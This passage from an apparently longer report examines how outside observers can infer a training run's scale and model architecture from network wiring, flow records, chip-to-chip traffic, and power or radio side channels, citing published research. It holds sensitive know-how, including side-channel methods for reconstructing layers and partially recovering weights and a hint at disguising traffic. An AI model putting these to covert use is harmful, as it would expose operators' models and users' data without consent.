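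Tensor parallelism can also extend beyond one server. Si and colleagues at Meta describe a method that splits a layer across two servers and overlaps the slow transfers between them with computation. An observer who assumed that a layer is split across at most eight GPUs, all in one server, could be wrong by a factor of two.

### Links between racks

Large training clusters commonly give each chip its own network port. These ports ran at 400 gigabits per second in the Llama cluster and run at 800 on the servers described in *Supercharging Olmo-core*. Thousands of chips sharing a few slow ports would be nearly useless for training one model.

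*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) applies this reasoning to companies that rent out computing power. It says that if a customer in 2024 asked for tens of thousands of AI chips on a high-bandwidth network, it was "much more likely" that the customer intended large-scale training. If the company also knew how long the customer used the hardware, it could tell whether a run above a given size had been possible. The paper treats that as possible grounds for closer investigation, not as proof that training took place.

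Fast links inside a rack are weaker evidence of training because they also help a company serve a finished model to users. Zhao and colleagues calculate that a system with 400-gigabit ports running DeepSeek-V3 could generate at most 67 tokens a second per user. With the links of an NVL72 rack, the theoretical limit rises to about 1,200. *RAPID-LLM* (2025), which presents a performance simulator, also reports that on grids of 24 to 36 chips, extra connections sped up serving but not training when the total bandwidth per chip stayed the same. An inspector trying to distinguish training from serving should look at the bandwidth between racks, across thousands of chips.

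Bandwidth usually decreases towards the top of a cluster's network, because full capacity everywhere would be expensive. Within one of Meta's pods, every chip could send at full speed. Between pods, the capacity was only a seventh of that, or about 57 gigabits a second per chip if all of them sent at once. The Llama run needed at least six pods, so some of its traffic had to use the lower-capacity connections between them.

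An observer would guess that Meta kept each copy of the model inside a pod and sent only data-parallel traffic between pods, since combining gradients tolerates delay. One copy of Llama took 128 chips (16 pipeline stages of 8 chips each), so a pod had room for 24 copies. Meta did make data parallelism the outermost level, though *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* adds that pipeline traffic may also pass through several layers of switches. But the observer could not have worked out the number of pipeline stages. The 2,048 tensor groups of eight chips could equally have formed 256 copies with 8 stages each, or 64 copies with 32 stages each.

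For its later network of more than 100,000 chips, Meta reduced the narrowing from 7:1 to 2.8:1. At the same port speed, each chip would get 143 gigabits a second. Si and colleagues explain that the change supports training with several kinds of parallelism at a larger scale, and that pipeline traffic may cross between zones, which are equivalent to the earlier pods. A rival who saw only the two ratios could have guessed this before the first job ran.

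The wiring inside a pod reveals less. *Efficient Pre-Training of LLMs via Topology-Aware Communication Alignment on More Than 9600 GPUs* (2025) reports a test with a scaled-down production model on 96 chips in two groups of racks. The slowest links, which ran between the groups, largely determined the communication overhead, and a server's position within its group hardly mattered. The best job placement also varied with the model's size and the type of chip. To predict placement, an observer would therefore need to know the model's size, which is one of the things they are trying to find out.

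### Storage links

Meta's storage system for Llama could sustain 2 terabytes a second and peak at 7. Training text used very little of this. A batch of 16.8 million tokens, at about four characters each, is 67 megabytes, and the chips went through one roughly every six seconds, or about 11 megabytes a second. Most of the capacity was for bursts of checkpoint writing.

Storage speed is a poor guide to the size of Llama's checkpoints, and therefore to the size of the model. In ten seconds at peak speed, the storage system could write 70 terabytes, which is 86 times the 810 gigabytes that the parameters occupy. A checkpoint also contains the optimizer's data, but that is only a few times larger than the parameters, which is too small to explain the gap.

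Comparisons of storage speed between clusters don't help much either. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster of 504 NVIDIA B200 chips with a maximum write speed of 250 gigabytes a second, or about 500 megabytes a second per chip. Meta's peak was about 285 megabytes a second per chip, for a much larger run. Fast storage suggests that the operator wants to save checkpoints often or with short pauses, or that it trains on video or other bulky data.

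### Links between buildings

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) describes how Meta trains one model across several neighbouring buildings. Bandwidth narrows by the same 2.8:1 ratio between buildings as between zones in one building. Backups or ordinary customer traffic would hardly need this much capacity per chip, so an inspector who saw these links would have good reason to suspect that single training jobs span the site.

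The delays suggest how Meta would divide such a job. A message between buildings takes 30 times as long as one within a rack, which favours keeping each copy of the model in one building and sending only gradients between copies, as Meta does. The number of copies is harder to guess. With more copies, a failed chip stops a smaller share of the work, but every copy needs enough memory for the whole model. Salpekar and colleagues tried several numbers and settled on 10 to 20, or roughly 5,000 to 10,000 chips per copy in their largest test, which used 98,000 chips.

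None of this reveals the model's size, but the same paper mentions it in passing when describing a hardware fault. The engineers traced the problem to 32 parameters "out of 2T total" in a single expert, which shows that Meta was training a mixture-of-experts model with 2 trillion parameters.

A lack of high-capacity links would not rule out training across sites, because a developer who accepted some loss of speed could train with less bandwidth. The copies of the model exchange gradients once per step, a step takes about 20 seconds, and much of the exchange happens while the chips are still computing.

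### Guesses compared with reported strategies

The layout of an eight-chip server suggests that tensor parallelism and experts should stay inside a server, with pipeline and data parallelism used between servers. Llama fits this pattern, but DeepSeek-V3 departs from it on both tensor parallelism and experts. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes 16 pipeline stages, experts spread over 64 chips in eight servers, and no tensor parallelism.

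Someone who knew the speed of the links as well as the number of chips might have made a better prediction. DeepSeek used the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links inside the server to comply with regulations. These links were only about four times as fast as the network ports, and Zhao and colleagues say that this made tensor parallelism inefficient. It would have been harder to predict how DeepSeek spread the experts across servers. DeepSeek made this practical by overlapping communication with computation and by changing the model. It divided V3's 256 experts into eight groups, one per server, and allowed each token to use experts on at most four servers. A token crosses the network once for each server and then moves over the faster links inside it, so the limit halves the worst-case network traffic.

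In this case the wiring influenced the architecture, but the influence didn't last. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the company removed the limit for its next model and redesigned the parallelism. A competitor who assumed the limit still applied would have been wrong.

Spreading experts across servers worked for DeepSeek but not for A.X K1, although both used servers with eight chips. The A.X K1 team first placed each group of experts on 32 H200 chips, with eight pipeline stages, and reached 95 TFLOP/s per chip. Placing each group on eight chips and using 16 stages raised the speed to 261 TFLOP/s per chip. The difference between the two projects came from the communication software and how well the network supported it, which a cabling plan would not show.

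Clusters with the same chip and nearly the same size can use different parallelism strategies. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training on 512 B200 chips with pipeline and expert parallelism. On the 504-chip cluster in *From Detection to Recovery*, Solar Open's developers instead used data parallelism, with six copies of the model, each spread over ten servers. *K2-V2* (2025) gives a similar contrast for the H200, where its developers dropped pipeline parallelism because they had enough memory and a small batch.

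| Model | Server | Reported strategy | Where the simple rule fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B | 8 × H100 | Tensor 8, pipeline 16, data 128 | It gives no pipeline or data figures |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8 × H800 | Pipeline 16, expert 64, no tensor | Tensor and expert parallelism |
| A.X K1 | 8 × H200 | Pipeline 16, expert 8, no tensor | Tensor parallelism |
| A.X K2 | 8 × B200 | Pipeline 8, expert 8, no tensor | Tensor parallelism |
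| K2-V2 | 8 × H200 | Tensor and data, no pipeline | Pipeline parallelism |
| Solar Open | 8 × B200 | Six copies, each on ten servers | Three of the 63 servers are spares, which obscures the grouping |

A competitor could replace the rule with software. For a given network, the simulator in *RAPID-LLM* finds the strategy with the shortest predicted running time among those that fit in memory. But the user has to supply the model, so a competitor could only test a list of candidate models.

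### Standard racks and custom networks

Much of a modern cluster's layout reveals the supplier rather than the operator's plans. Every buyer of an NVL72 rack gets the same 72 chips on the same links. The choice of chip often determines the general shape of the network as well. *On Topology's Role in ML Training Performance* (McClure, Wilson et al., 2026) compares the two common shapes. Most clusters of graphics chips use a Clos network, which has layers of switches and many alternative paths. Google's TPU chips use a torus, a grid that wraps around at the edges, with each chip connected directly to its neighbours.

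The side lengths of a torus can hint at the sizes of a job's parallelism groups, because a developer can assign one kind of parallelism to each dimension of the grid. However, Google can use optical switches to cut a large torus into smaller ones, so the next job may run on a torus with different dimensions from the one an inspector sees.

Less common designs reveal more about what an operator expects to run. *Folding Tensor and Sequence Parallelism for Memory-Efficient Transformer Training & Inference* (2026) describes a cluster of AMD's MI300X chips with a "rails-only" network. A rail links the chips in the same position in different servers, and this network has no direct path from one rail to another. The network is slightly slower than a Clos network unless the developer arranges the work to avoid traffic between rails. An observer could infer that the operator planned to arrange its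 work this way, but the operator might simply have wanted a cheaper network with simpler wiring.

DeepSeek's design is ambiguous in the same way. Each of a server's eight chips has a separate network, so data sent to a differently numbered chip in another server also has to move between chips inside a server. This suits the way V3 forwards tokens to its experts, but it is also cheaper. Zhao and colleagues estimate that it costs about $4,400 per chip, compared with about $7,500 for a conventional network with three layers of switches.

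Extra network capacity is harder to explain as a way to save money. Meta paid for wider links between zones and equally wide links between buildings. Both suggest larger jobs that span more of the site, and that inference is correct.

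## What do traffic patterns between chips reveal?

A cluster's cabling limits how an operator can divide a model among the chips, and the traffic on the cables shows which division the operator chose. Flow records from the network switches give the endpoints, size and timing of each transfer but not its content. Existing software can use one minute of these records to work out which chips are training the same model and how they share the work. An observer who makes a few assumptions could also estimate the model's size, layer width and batch size.

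### Jobs, steps and parallelism

Training traffic is regular because every step repeats the same calculations in the same order. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes each chip exchanging data with only a few others, in bursts lasting milliseconds, and sending little while it computes. Pipeline stages pass results to their neighbours many times per step, while data-parallel groups usually combine their gradients once, just before the optimizer update.

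In 2025, researchers at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Huawei Cloud described LLMPrism, a system that reconstructs training runs from flow records. It helps a cloud company find out why a customer's training is slow without looking inside the customer's software. It works in four stages:

1. It groups the chips into jobs. Chips that exchange data, directly or through other chips, belong to the same job.
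2. It divides each job's flows into training steps. Transfers within a step follow one another in a steady rhythm, so a change in the gaps between them marks the start of a new step.
3. It identifies the type of parallelism between each pair of chips. Pipeline messages within a step are all the same size. Data-parallel flows vary, because the software sends the gradients in batches of different sizes.
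4. It rebuilds the timeline. Once each flow has a label, the transfer times show when a chip was communicating and, by subtraction, when it was computing.

LLMPrism correctly identified all the jobs and their parallelism from one minute of flows, and its timelines were within 0.3 per cent of the true ones. The researchers evaluated it on a large commercial training platform, where it had been running since October 2024 and customers had little reason to disguise their traffic. An operator that wanted to disguise its traffic could, for example, pad all its gradient transfers to one size, which would make them look like pipeline messages.

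LLMPrism misses the traffic inside a server, because that traffic never reaches a switch. In the Llama 3 405B run, this would have hidden tensor parallelism completely. The visible flows would have linked the 16,384 chips into eight separate groups of 2,048, with one chip from each group in every server. An observer who took these for eight jobs would underestimate the run's compute by a factor of eight. But all eight groups would start and finish their steps together, which would suggest that they are connected inside the servers.

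Alibaba Cloud uses a similar method on a platform with more than 40,000 chips. *SkeletonHunter* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) explains that the company cannot see how its customers have built their models, so it uses periodic bursts of traffic to infer which chips communicate during training. Two ordinary servers can monitor about 2,000 training jobs at once. The system found network failures with 98.2 per cent precision and 99.3 per cent recall, but these figures measure fault detection and are only weak evidence of how accurately it could identify a parallelism strategy. Still, a developer who rents chips may already be exposing its traffic patterns to the cloud company.

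An observer needs to see the traffic flows, because the chips' positions don't reliably indicate what type of traffic passes between them. Meta let data-parallel traffic travel the furthest across its network. *MegaScale* (2024) describes training on more than 10,000 chips, where the developers instead placed data-parallel groups close together and let pipeline traffic travel further.

Flow records can also show whether several jobs are training one model, which job logs don't reveal. Suppose an operator logs four jobs with 4,096 chips each. If the four exchange gradients at every step, an inspector should add their compute together.

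### Pipeline messages and layer width

Each pipeline message contains the results that one stage passes to the next. Avesani and colleagues give its size as:

message size = sequences × tokens per sequence × layer width × bytes per value

If each of Llama's messages carried one sequence of 8,192 tokens, with a layer width of 16,384 and two bytes per value, its size would be 8,192 × 16,384 × 2 bytes, or 256 MiB (a MiB is 2²⁰ bytes). An observer who saw a 256 MiB message and correctly guessed two bytes per value could calculate that it contained 2²⁷ values, about 134 million. They could not work out the layer width, because a width of 8,192 with 16,384 tokens gives the same number of values, as does a width of 32,768 with 4,096 tokens.

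The product does rule out some designs. Every factor of 2²⁷ is a power of two, so the width must be as well. This excludes OPT-175B's width of 12,288.

The observer would also have to account for how the software divides each message. Chu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Llama 3 Training with Efficient Parallelism Strategies*, note that developers often combine tensor parallelism with a method that gives each chip in the group a segment of the sequence. Each of the eight chips in a server could then send its own 32 MiB segment. An observer who knew the sequence length but mistook one segment for the whole message would calculate a width of 2,048. Meta's software also spread the data between any two chips over 16 network flows to balance the load. Each flow would then carry 2 MiB, and an observer who mistook one flow for the whole message would calculate a width of 128. The observer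 therefore has to add up all the flows between each pair of chips, then add the totals for all the pairs between the same two servers.

Message counts can also mislead an observer about how many sequences were processed. Each of Meta's 16 pipeline stages held several non-adjacent portions of the model, so a sequence went through all the stages more than once. Meta's description implies one layer per portion, or eight rounds. Each data-parallel group processed 16 sequences per step, so a stage would send 128 forward messages to the next stage, which an observer could mistake for 128 sequences. The observer could find the true number by checking the link from the last stage back to the first. Each sequence would use this link seven times instead of eight, so the link would carry 112 forward messages, and the difference between the two counts is the number of sequences, 16.

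Changes in these messages would also reveal parts of the training schedule. Early in the run, Meta doubled both the sequence length and the number of tokens per batch. If the chips were still grouped the same way, each message would have doubled in size, while the number of messages per step stayed the same. When Meta later doubled only the batch size, the number of messages per step would have doubled, while their size stayed the same. An observer could distinguish the two changes unless Meta also regrouped the chips at the same time. Chu and colleagues report that Meta did increase the number of chips during training.

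The move to very long texts would look different in the traffic. Meta increased the sequence length to 131,072 tokens but split each sequence across 16 servers, so each chip still handled segments of 8,192 tokens and the messages stayed the same size. But the number of data-parallel groups fell from 128 to eight, and the servers that shared a sequence began to exchange data inside every layer. LLMPrism's method depends on this kind of information about which chips communicate and when.

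### Gradient traffic and model size

Data-parallel traffic is a more direct guide to the number of parameters, because there is one gradient per parameter. The standard operation for combining gradients is an all-reduce, which adds up the gradients from all the groups and returns the total to each of them. In the common ring version, the chips divide the gradients into pieces and pass them around a circle twice, once to add them up and once to distribute the totals. For d data-parallel groups, each chip sends:

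bytes per step ≈ 2 × (d − 1)/d × parameters on the chip × bytes per value

An alternative version arranges the chips in a tree. Avesani and colleagues show that the tree version moves the same total amount of data but that some chips send more than others, so an observer should average over all the chips.

Llama's tensor and pipeline parallelism split the model into 8 × 16 = 128 shares of about 3.16 billion parameters each. Training also used 128 data-parallel groups, though the two numbers need not match. With two-byte gradients, the formula gives 12.56 gigabytes per chip per step. An observer who measured this amount could work backward to 3.16 billion parameters per chip, then multiply by 128 shares to get about 405 billion.

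The number of data-parallel groups hardly affects the result, since (d − 1)/d is close to one for any large d, but the number of shares matters much more. If the observer assumed that the eight chips in a server held identical copies when each held a different slice, they would count only 16 shares and estimate 51 billion parameters. Being unable to see traffic inside the servers is therefore a serious obstacle. The observer can't safely assume eight-way tensor parallelism either, because Llama used it but DeepSeek-V3 used no tensor parallelism.

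Modern training software complicates the formula further because it often shards the model's data to save memory. Each chip in a data-parallel group then stores only part of the data and gets the rest from the others when needed. *MegaScale* explains that sharding only the optimizer's data splits the all-reduce into two operations. A reduce-scatter gives each chip the total gradients for its own part, and an all-gather then distributes the updated parameters. The ring version consists of the same two operations, so the total traffic does not change if all the values have the same format.

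Full sharding also divides the parameters. According to *AMSP* (2023), the chips gather them before the forward pass, discard them, and gather them again before the backward pass. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) gives the total traffic as 1.5 times that of plain data parallelism.

Meta used a mixture of these methods. It sharded the optimizer's data and gradients, gathered the parameters once per step and combined gradients in a four-byte format. If it sent the parameters as two-byte values, each chip sent 6.3 gigabytes of parameters and 12.6 gigabytes of gradients, or 18.8 gigabytes in total. An observer who used the simple formula with two-byte values would have estimated 608 billion parameters, 50% more than the true number.

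| Method | Gigabytes sent per chip per step | Parameters, from the simple two-byte formula |
|---|---|---|
| Plain data parallelism or sharded optimizer, two-byte values | 12.6 | 405 billion |
| Full sharding, two-byte values | 18.8 | 608 billion |
| Meta's method, two-byte parameters and four-byte gradients | 18.8 | 608 billion |
| Plain data parallelism, four-byte gradients | 25.1 | 810 billion |

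Full sharding and Meta's method produce the same total traffic, but an observer could tell them apart with a timeline of the exchanges. Full sharding has three exchanges of 6.3 gigabytes each, while Meta's method has one of 6.3 gigabytes and one of 12.6 gigabytes.

Some pipeline schedules also combine gradients several times per step, which Chu and colleagues describe as using more traffic to save memory. When each data-parallel group had at least 32 sequences, Meta kept the full gradients in memory and combined them at the end. With fewer sequences, as in the main configuration, it ran all the forward passes before the backward passes, which also avoided repeated exchanges. An observer who did not know the schedule could mistake the traffic from repeated exchanges for that of a larger model.

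### Combining the two kinds of traffic

Pipeline messages fix the product of width and tokens, and gradient traffic gives the number of parameters. Together they nearly determine the model's shape. For a dense model, parameters ≈ 12 × layers × width², so each possible width implies a number of layers:

| Layer width | Tokens per 256 MiB message | Layers needed for 405 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
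| 4,096 | 32,768 | 2,012 |
| 8,192 | 16,384 | 503 |
| 16,384 | 8,192 | 126 |
| 32,768 | 4,096 | 31 |

An observer who knew other large models would choose the third row, which has a layer width of 16,384 and 126 layers, because its ratio of width to number of layers is 130, close to OPT-175B's 128. The ratios in the neighbouring rows are about 16 and 1,060.

The observer can also calculate the batch size from the number of data-parallel groups, the sequences in each group and the tokens per sequence. They can then calculate the FLOP per step and, with the step time and number of chips, the utilisation, instead of guessing it. A competitor would learn how efficient the operator's software is, and an inspector would get a much better estimate of total compute than a job log allows.

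These calculations are easier when the answer is already known. LLMPrism's tests covered jobs, parallelism and timing, but not layer widths or parameter counts. Errors also carry over from one calculation to the next, so an observer who started with 608 billion parameters would get 189 layers instead of 126. But the possible mistakes are mostly simple factors such as 1.5, two or eight, and a skilled observer could try each one and reject those that implied an odd design. Flow records would not show the learning rate or the mix of training data, since neither needs to change the size or timing of a transfer.

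Traffic from a finished model in use can also be informative. *Characterizing Communication Patterns in Distributed Large Language Model Inference* (2025) gives formulas for the amount of data that chips exchange while serving users. Serving involves no gradients, so an inspector could treat regular, model-sized exchanges in a supposed serving cluster as a sign of training. Serving traffic could also reveal the layer width. The model generates one token at a time for each user, so the size of a pipeline message depends on how many users it is serving. For Llama, each token adds 32,768 bytes. An observer who saw the exact sizes of many such messages could find this common factor and divide it by two bytes per value to get the width, 16,384.

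### Mixture-of-experts traffic

When a mixture-of-experts model has its experts on different chips, all the chips in the group send tokens to one another at about the same time, a pattern called all-to-all. Some methods for splitting long sequences produce the same pattern, but with transfers of equal size. The traffic to an expert depends on how many tokens are routed to it, so uneven all-to-all traffic is a good sign of a mixture-of-experts model. Software that treats all uneven flows as data parallelism could misclassify this traffic.

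The number of chips exchanging expert traffic shows how widely the operator has spread the experts. For DeepSeek-V3, an observer would see groups of 64 chips across eight servers. A.X K1 and A.X K2 kept each group of experts on eight chips, so if those chips shared a server, the switches between servers would record no expert traffic.

The amount of data in one layer is roughly:

bytes sent per chip ≈ tokens on the chip × copies of each token × layer width × bytes per value

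As with pipeline messages, an observer can measure only a product, in this case the number of copies of each token times the model's width. Four copies in a model with a width of 8,192 produce as much traffic as eight copies with a width of 4,096. The number of copies can also differ from the number of experts that a token uses. DeepSeek-V3, for example, sends only one copy to each server, even if the token uses several experts there. A switch would record the traffic between servers but not the distribution inside them. It also wouldn't show that each chip held four experts, since two larger experts could receive the same tokens.

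Uneven traffic between chips may interest a competitor. *Charon* (2026), which presents a simulator for training and serving, lists routing and load balancing among the overheads of spreading experts over chips. If some experts receive far more tokens than others, their chips become a bottleneck while the rest wait. Flow records would show how well the developer had balanced the load, and whether a change to the training method had helped.

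Gradient traffic can reveal the full size of a mixture-of-experts model, which a job log cannot. Even if a model with 4 trillion parameters uses only a tenth of them per token, the chips have to combine gradients for all 4 trillion. An observer could use the compute to estimate the active parameters and the gradient traffic to estimate the total. This works only if the cluster holds at least two copies of each expert, because the gradients of an expert with a single copy don't need to be combined across chips and so don't appear in the data-parallel traffic.

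More detailed routing records would also endanger users' privacy. In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) used the experts that the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b chose for each token to recover 91.2 per cent of the tokens in 32-token passages. Ordinary flow records during training combine the traffic of thousands of tokens, so they contain far less information about any one token.

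### Links inside a server

Most of the data that chips exchanged in the Llama run probably stayed inside servers and never reached a network switch. In the basic form of tensor parallelism that Avesani and colleagues describe, the chips perform four all-reduce operations per layer, two in the forward pass and two in the backward. Each one covers as much data as a full pipeline message. A Llama chip with eight layers would perform 32 of these operations per sequence and send about 240 gigabytes per step to the other chips in its server, around 13 times its gradient traffic.

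This traffic travels over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between chips. An observer with detailed NVLink records could count the 32 operations per sequence, divide by four, and find that the stage has eight layers, without assuming anything about the model's shape. They would also know that the eight chips held slices of one model, which would remove the main uncertainty in the parameter estimate.

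Researchers have shown that NVLink activity can identify programs, though they have shown this only for small programs on old hardware. In *NVBleed*, Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025) used traffic counters and transfer delays to distinguish 18 known programs: ten deep-learning models and eight molecular simulations. They tested NVIDIA's P100 (2016) and V100 (2017) chips. Their best F1 score, a measure that penalises both false and missed identifications, was 97.8 per cent with two V100 chips. With eight chips, it was 85.4 per cent on the V100 machine and 90.9 per cent on the P100. Random guessing among 18 programs would be right less than 6 per cent of the time.

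The models included AlexNet and ResNet-50, image classifiers with far fewer parameters than a modern language model. The software already had examples of every program, so it chose from a known list. Zhang and colleagues left extracting layer settings for future work. They also did not test NVSwitch, which connects the chips inside newer NVIDIA servers, so the results may not carry over to the servers that trained Llama.

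Less frequent readings of NVLink activity gave only partial protection. In a separate test, the researchers used this activity to identify which of 50 animated characters a program was drawing. With one reading per second, the F1 score was still above 40 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for random guessing.

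## Can power and electromagnetic signals reveal a model's architecture?

Traffic records show how chips share a model, but not what each chip is calculating. A chip's current draw and faint radio emissions vary with the operation it is performing, so they contain information about the model's layers. Security researchers have used these unintended physical traces, called side channels, to reconstruct most of the layers of models running on a single graphics card, in some cases from several metres away. None of the experiments described here tested a model split over several chips, so the results may not apply to large clusters.

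### Why layers affect power and radio signals

A chip runs a model as a series of operations. Multiplying large tables of numbers keeps its arithmetic units busy and draws a lot of current. During simpler operations, such as replacing every negative number with zero, the chip spends most of its time moving numbers to and from memory. It finishes each operation and idles briefly before starting the next. Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, recorded these pauses as sharp drops in the signal from a card's power cable. The drops divide the signal into one segment per operation, and an observer can compare each segment's strength and length with recordings of known operations.

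The signal in these recordings depended on the type of operation and the amount of data, but not on the values of the numbers. When the researchers processed more images at once, the signal grew stronger until all the card's cores were busy, and after that the operations took longer. Recordings from a power cable can therefore reveal a model's architecture without revealing its weights.

Some parts of a graphics card, such as the clock that times its memory, switch at a steady rate and emit a radio wave. When the chip reads or writes memory, the strength of the wave changes, much as speech changes the strength of an AM broadcast. Each type of layer uses memory in its own pattern, which an antenna can pick up.

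Zhan, Zhang and colleagues found in *Graphics Peeping Unit* that emissions from the memory clocks of NVIDIA and AMD cards often travel more than six metres and can pass through thick walls. Manufacturers vary the clock's frequency slightly to meet limits on radio interference, but this only spreads the energy over a wider band. The researchers used the emissions to identify which web page someone had opened, with up to 93.2 per cent accuracy at six metres. Their experiments did not involve AI models. When they told both manufacturers, NVIDIA said it would take the findings into account in future designs, and AMD said it had not found an effective fix.

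What an observer can learn depends on where the sensor is:

- A sensor on a power cable follows the total current flowing to a chip. The magnetic field weakens quickly with distance, so the sensor has to be within millimetres of the cable.
- A probe at the chip picks up emissions from a small area of silicon. It can detect the tiny differences that individual numbers make, which is why researchers use it to recover weights. They may have to remove the heat sink or open the chip's packaging first.
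- An antenna at a distance needs no contact with the machine, but the signal is weak and mixed with noise from other equipment.

An inspector checking compliance could install a cable sensor with the operator's consent. An antenna is more of a concern if a visitor or neighbour uses it without consent.

### Reconstructing the architecture

Early experiments used processors far simpler than those in a data centre. In *CSI Neural Network*, Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2018) held a probe close to two microcontrollers, the small processors found in household devices. The largest network they describe had three hidden layers (those between the input and the output) with six, five and five neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and applies a simple function to the total. The multiplications and the function looked so different in the recordings that the researchers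 could count the neurons by eye.

The researchers identified the functions by timing them. On the simpler processor, the fastest took about 6 microseconds and the slowest about 814. Two others had almost the same average time, but their times varied differently with the input. The boundaries between layers were harder to see, so they tested whether each neuron's activity fitted the network's original inputs better than the outputs of earlier neurons.

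Batina and colleagues needed to know the model's inputs, but not its architecture or training data. They also opened the packaging of the simpler processor to get a cleaner signal. Their success on microcontrollers did not show that larger models were at risk, because a graphics chip performs thousands of calculations at once, while a microcontroller performs them more or less one at a time.

Maia and colleagues studied graphics cards running much deeper networks, using a $3 magnetic sensor that took 47,000 readings a second. They trained software to recognise operations from recordings of 500 networks, then tested it on 64 randomly generated networks, most with 30 to 50 layers, and on some well-known designs. The networks included convolutional layers, which slide small filters over an image, and recurrent layers, which process a sequence one element at a time.

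On an NVIDIA Titan V card, the software assigned 96.8 per cent of the readings to the correct operation. It recovered the exact sequence of operations for 40 of the 64 networks. On average, a reconstructed sequence needed about 12 corrections per 100 operations. Most mistakes involved short or rarely used operations. The software also estimated the settings of convolutional layers, such as filter size, with 96 to 97 per cent accuracy.

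The researchers improved these estimates by using the fact that each layer's output has to fit the next layer's input, so an observer who misjudges one layer can often correct the mistake from the layers around it. As a final check, they rebuilt seven well-known image classifiers from their signals and trained the copies from scratch. The copies performed about as well as the originals. For ResNet-101, which has 101 layers, the original classified 91.6 per cent of test images correctly and the copy 91.9 per cent.

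The sensor is cheap, but the observer has to know the size of the inputs and, for the best results, own the same type of card and use the same software as the target. In the version of their paper published in 2022, Maia and colleagues also assume that the observer knows the batch size. According to the earlier version, the batch size is needed to estimate layer settings but not to find the sequence of operations. When the researchers tested a type of card that was missing from the training recordings, accuracy ranged from 61 to 94 per cent and was highest when the recordings came from similar cards.

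The next advance came in 2022, when *CLAIRVOYANCE*, by Liang, Zhan and colleagues, used radio emissions to study neural networks on graphics cards from a distance and through obstacles. In February 2026, Xiao, Feng and colleagues presented a more detailed method, ModelSpy, in *Peering Inside the Black-Box*. It reconstructs networks that its software has never encountered, including their layer settings. They tested it on 260 such networks and five NVIDIA consumer cards released between 2020 and 2023. Some of the networks were transformers, the design used by Llama and nearly all other large language models. These included variants of BERT, a small language model from 2018.

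ModelSpy identified the correct layer type at 97.6 per cent of the time points in the signals. It also estimated 94.0 per cent of the hyperparameters correctly, including the layer width of transformers. Longer-running layers count for more in the first figure, so it slightly overstates how good the reconstructions were. When the researchers compared whole sequences of layers, variants of BERT needed about 9 corrections per 100 layers and variants of ResNet-101 about 20. The average was 14, compared with 49 when they applied Maia and colleagues' method to the same radio signals.

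Of the paper's 141,000 trials, only 26,000 were radio recordings, and the researchers used half of those for testing. In the other 115,000, they used software on their own machines to record memory activity, a quick way to produce training examples. Training on memory activity before the radio recordings raised the accuracy of layer labelling from 92.5 to 97.6 per cent. This supports the physical explanation, since memory activity would help little if it did not shape the radio signal.

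The reported range is six metres, but the main accuracy figures come from an antenna one metre from the computer. In a separate test with one card, layer labelling was 86.7 per cent accurate at five metres and 42.3 per cent accurate at seven. Walls made less difference than distance. Behind concrete, the accuracy of the hyperparameter estimates fell from 88.4 to 85.7 per cent.

Xiao and colleagues needed training data from a setup similar to the target's, but they did not need to know the type of model, the number of layers, the input size or the batch size. When they trained the software on one generation of cards and tested it on the other, it labelled layers with an average accuracy of 70.5 per cent. Changing the software library had a similar effect. Training only on networks run in PyTorch gave 66.9 per cent accuracy on networks run in TensorFlow, a rival library, but training on both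 raised this to 95.0 per cent.

An observer who only has to choose from a short list of known models can use far slower readings. *Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) used the built-in power and temperature sensors of an NVIDIA A40, a data-centre chip, taking seven readings a second for two minutes while the chip ran transformers of up to about 3 billion parameters. The software identified a language model's family with 95 per cent accuracy and distinguished different numbers of layers and attention heads (parts of a layer that relate tokens to one another) with 100 per cent accuracy.

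These results show that the software could identify a model, not reconstruct one, because it had already seen examples of every model. The researchers also let the chip cool to the same temperature before each recording, although they argue that this would be unnecessary for a model that runs continuously. NVIDIA responded that operators should disable such readings for security-sensitive work, but an inspector might want operators to keep them enabled.

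### Recovering the weights

Weights are much harder to recover because the observer has to detect the effect of individual numbers. The basic method is to take every plausible value of a weight, predict how the signal would vary with known inputs if that value were correct, and see which prediction best fits the recordings. Batina and colleagues did this on a microcontroller with about 1,000 recordings, assuming the weight was between −5 and 5. Small errors in the estimate hardly affect the network. In one case, the true weight was 0.89 and the estimate was 0.890625.

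Graphics chips perform many multiplications at once, so the signals overlap. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2025) still recovered weights of convolutional networks from a small NVIDIA chip made for devices such as robots. That work targeted the chip's general-purpose arithmetic units, but large models rely mainly on Tensor Cores, specialised units that multiply blocks of numbers much faster.

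*Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) also recovered weights from Tensor Cores, in this case all 288 first-layer weights of a two-layer convolutional network on an NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano, another small chip for devices. Its improvement was to predict the combined signal of a whole group of calculations that used the same weight, instead of treating all but one of them as noise. The attack needed at most hundreds of thousands of recordings, compared with millions in *BarraCUDA*. When it combined several moments from each recording, it recovered one weight with only about 10,000 recordings.

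The conditions were favourable. The chip's silicon is exposed, so the probe could sit right next to it. The researchers also chose the network's inputs and set three of every four to zero, so that each result depended on only one unknown weight. Someone observing an ordinary job could not choose the inputs. Llama 3 405B also has 1.4 billion times as many parameters as the layer they recovered.

The same paper includes an exploratory test on Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. It ran on an RTX 4090, a powerful consumer graphics card, with an antenna 100 centimetres away behind glass. The researchers targeted three weights, each from a different table in the model. For each, they assumed they already knew the seven other weights in the same calculation, which left 5,106 possible values. After 2 million recordings, the correct value ranked first for one weight, fifth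 for another and twelfth for the third. Horvath and colleagues conclude that information about weights reaches the antenna, but that exploiting it is not yet practical.

The researchers could read simpler facts from the antenna's signal much more easily. They could count the tokens the model generated, because each token required another pass through the layers, and they could see that larger batches took longer.

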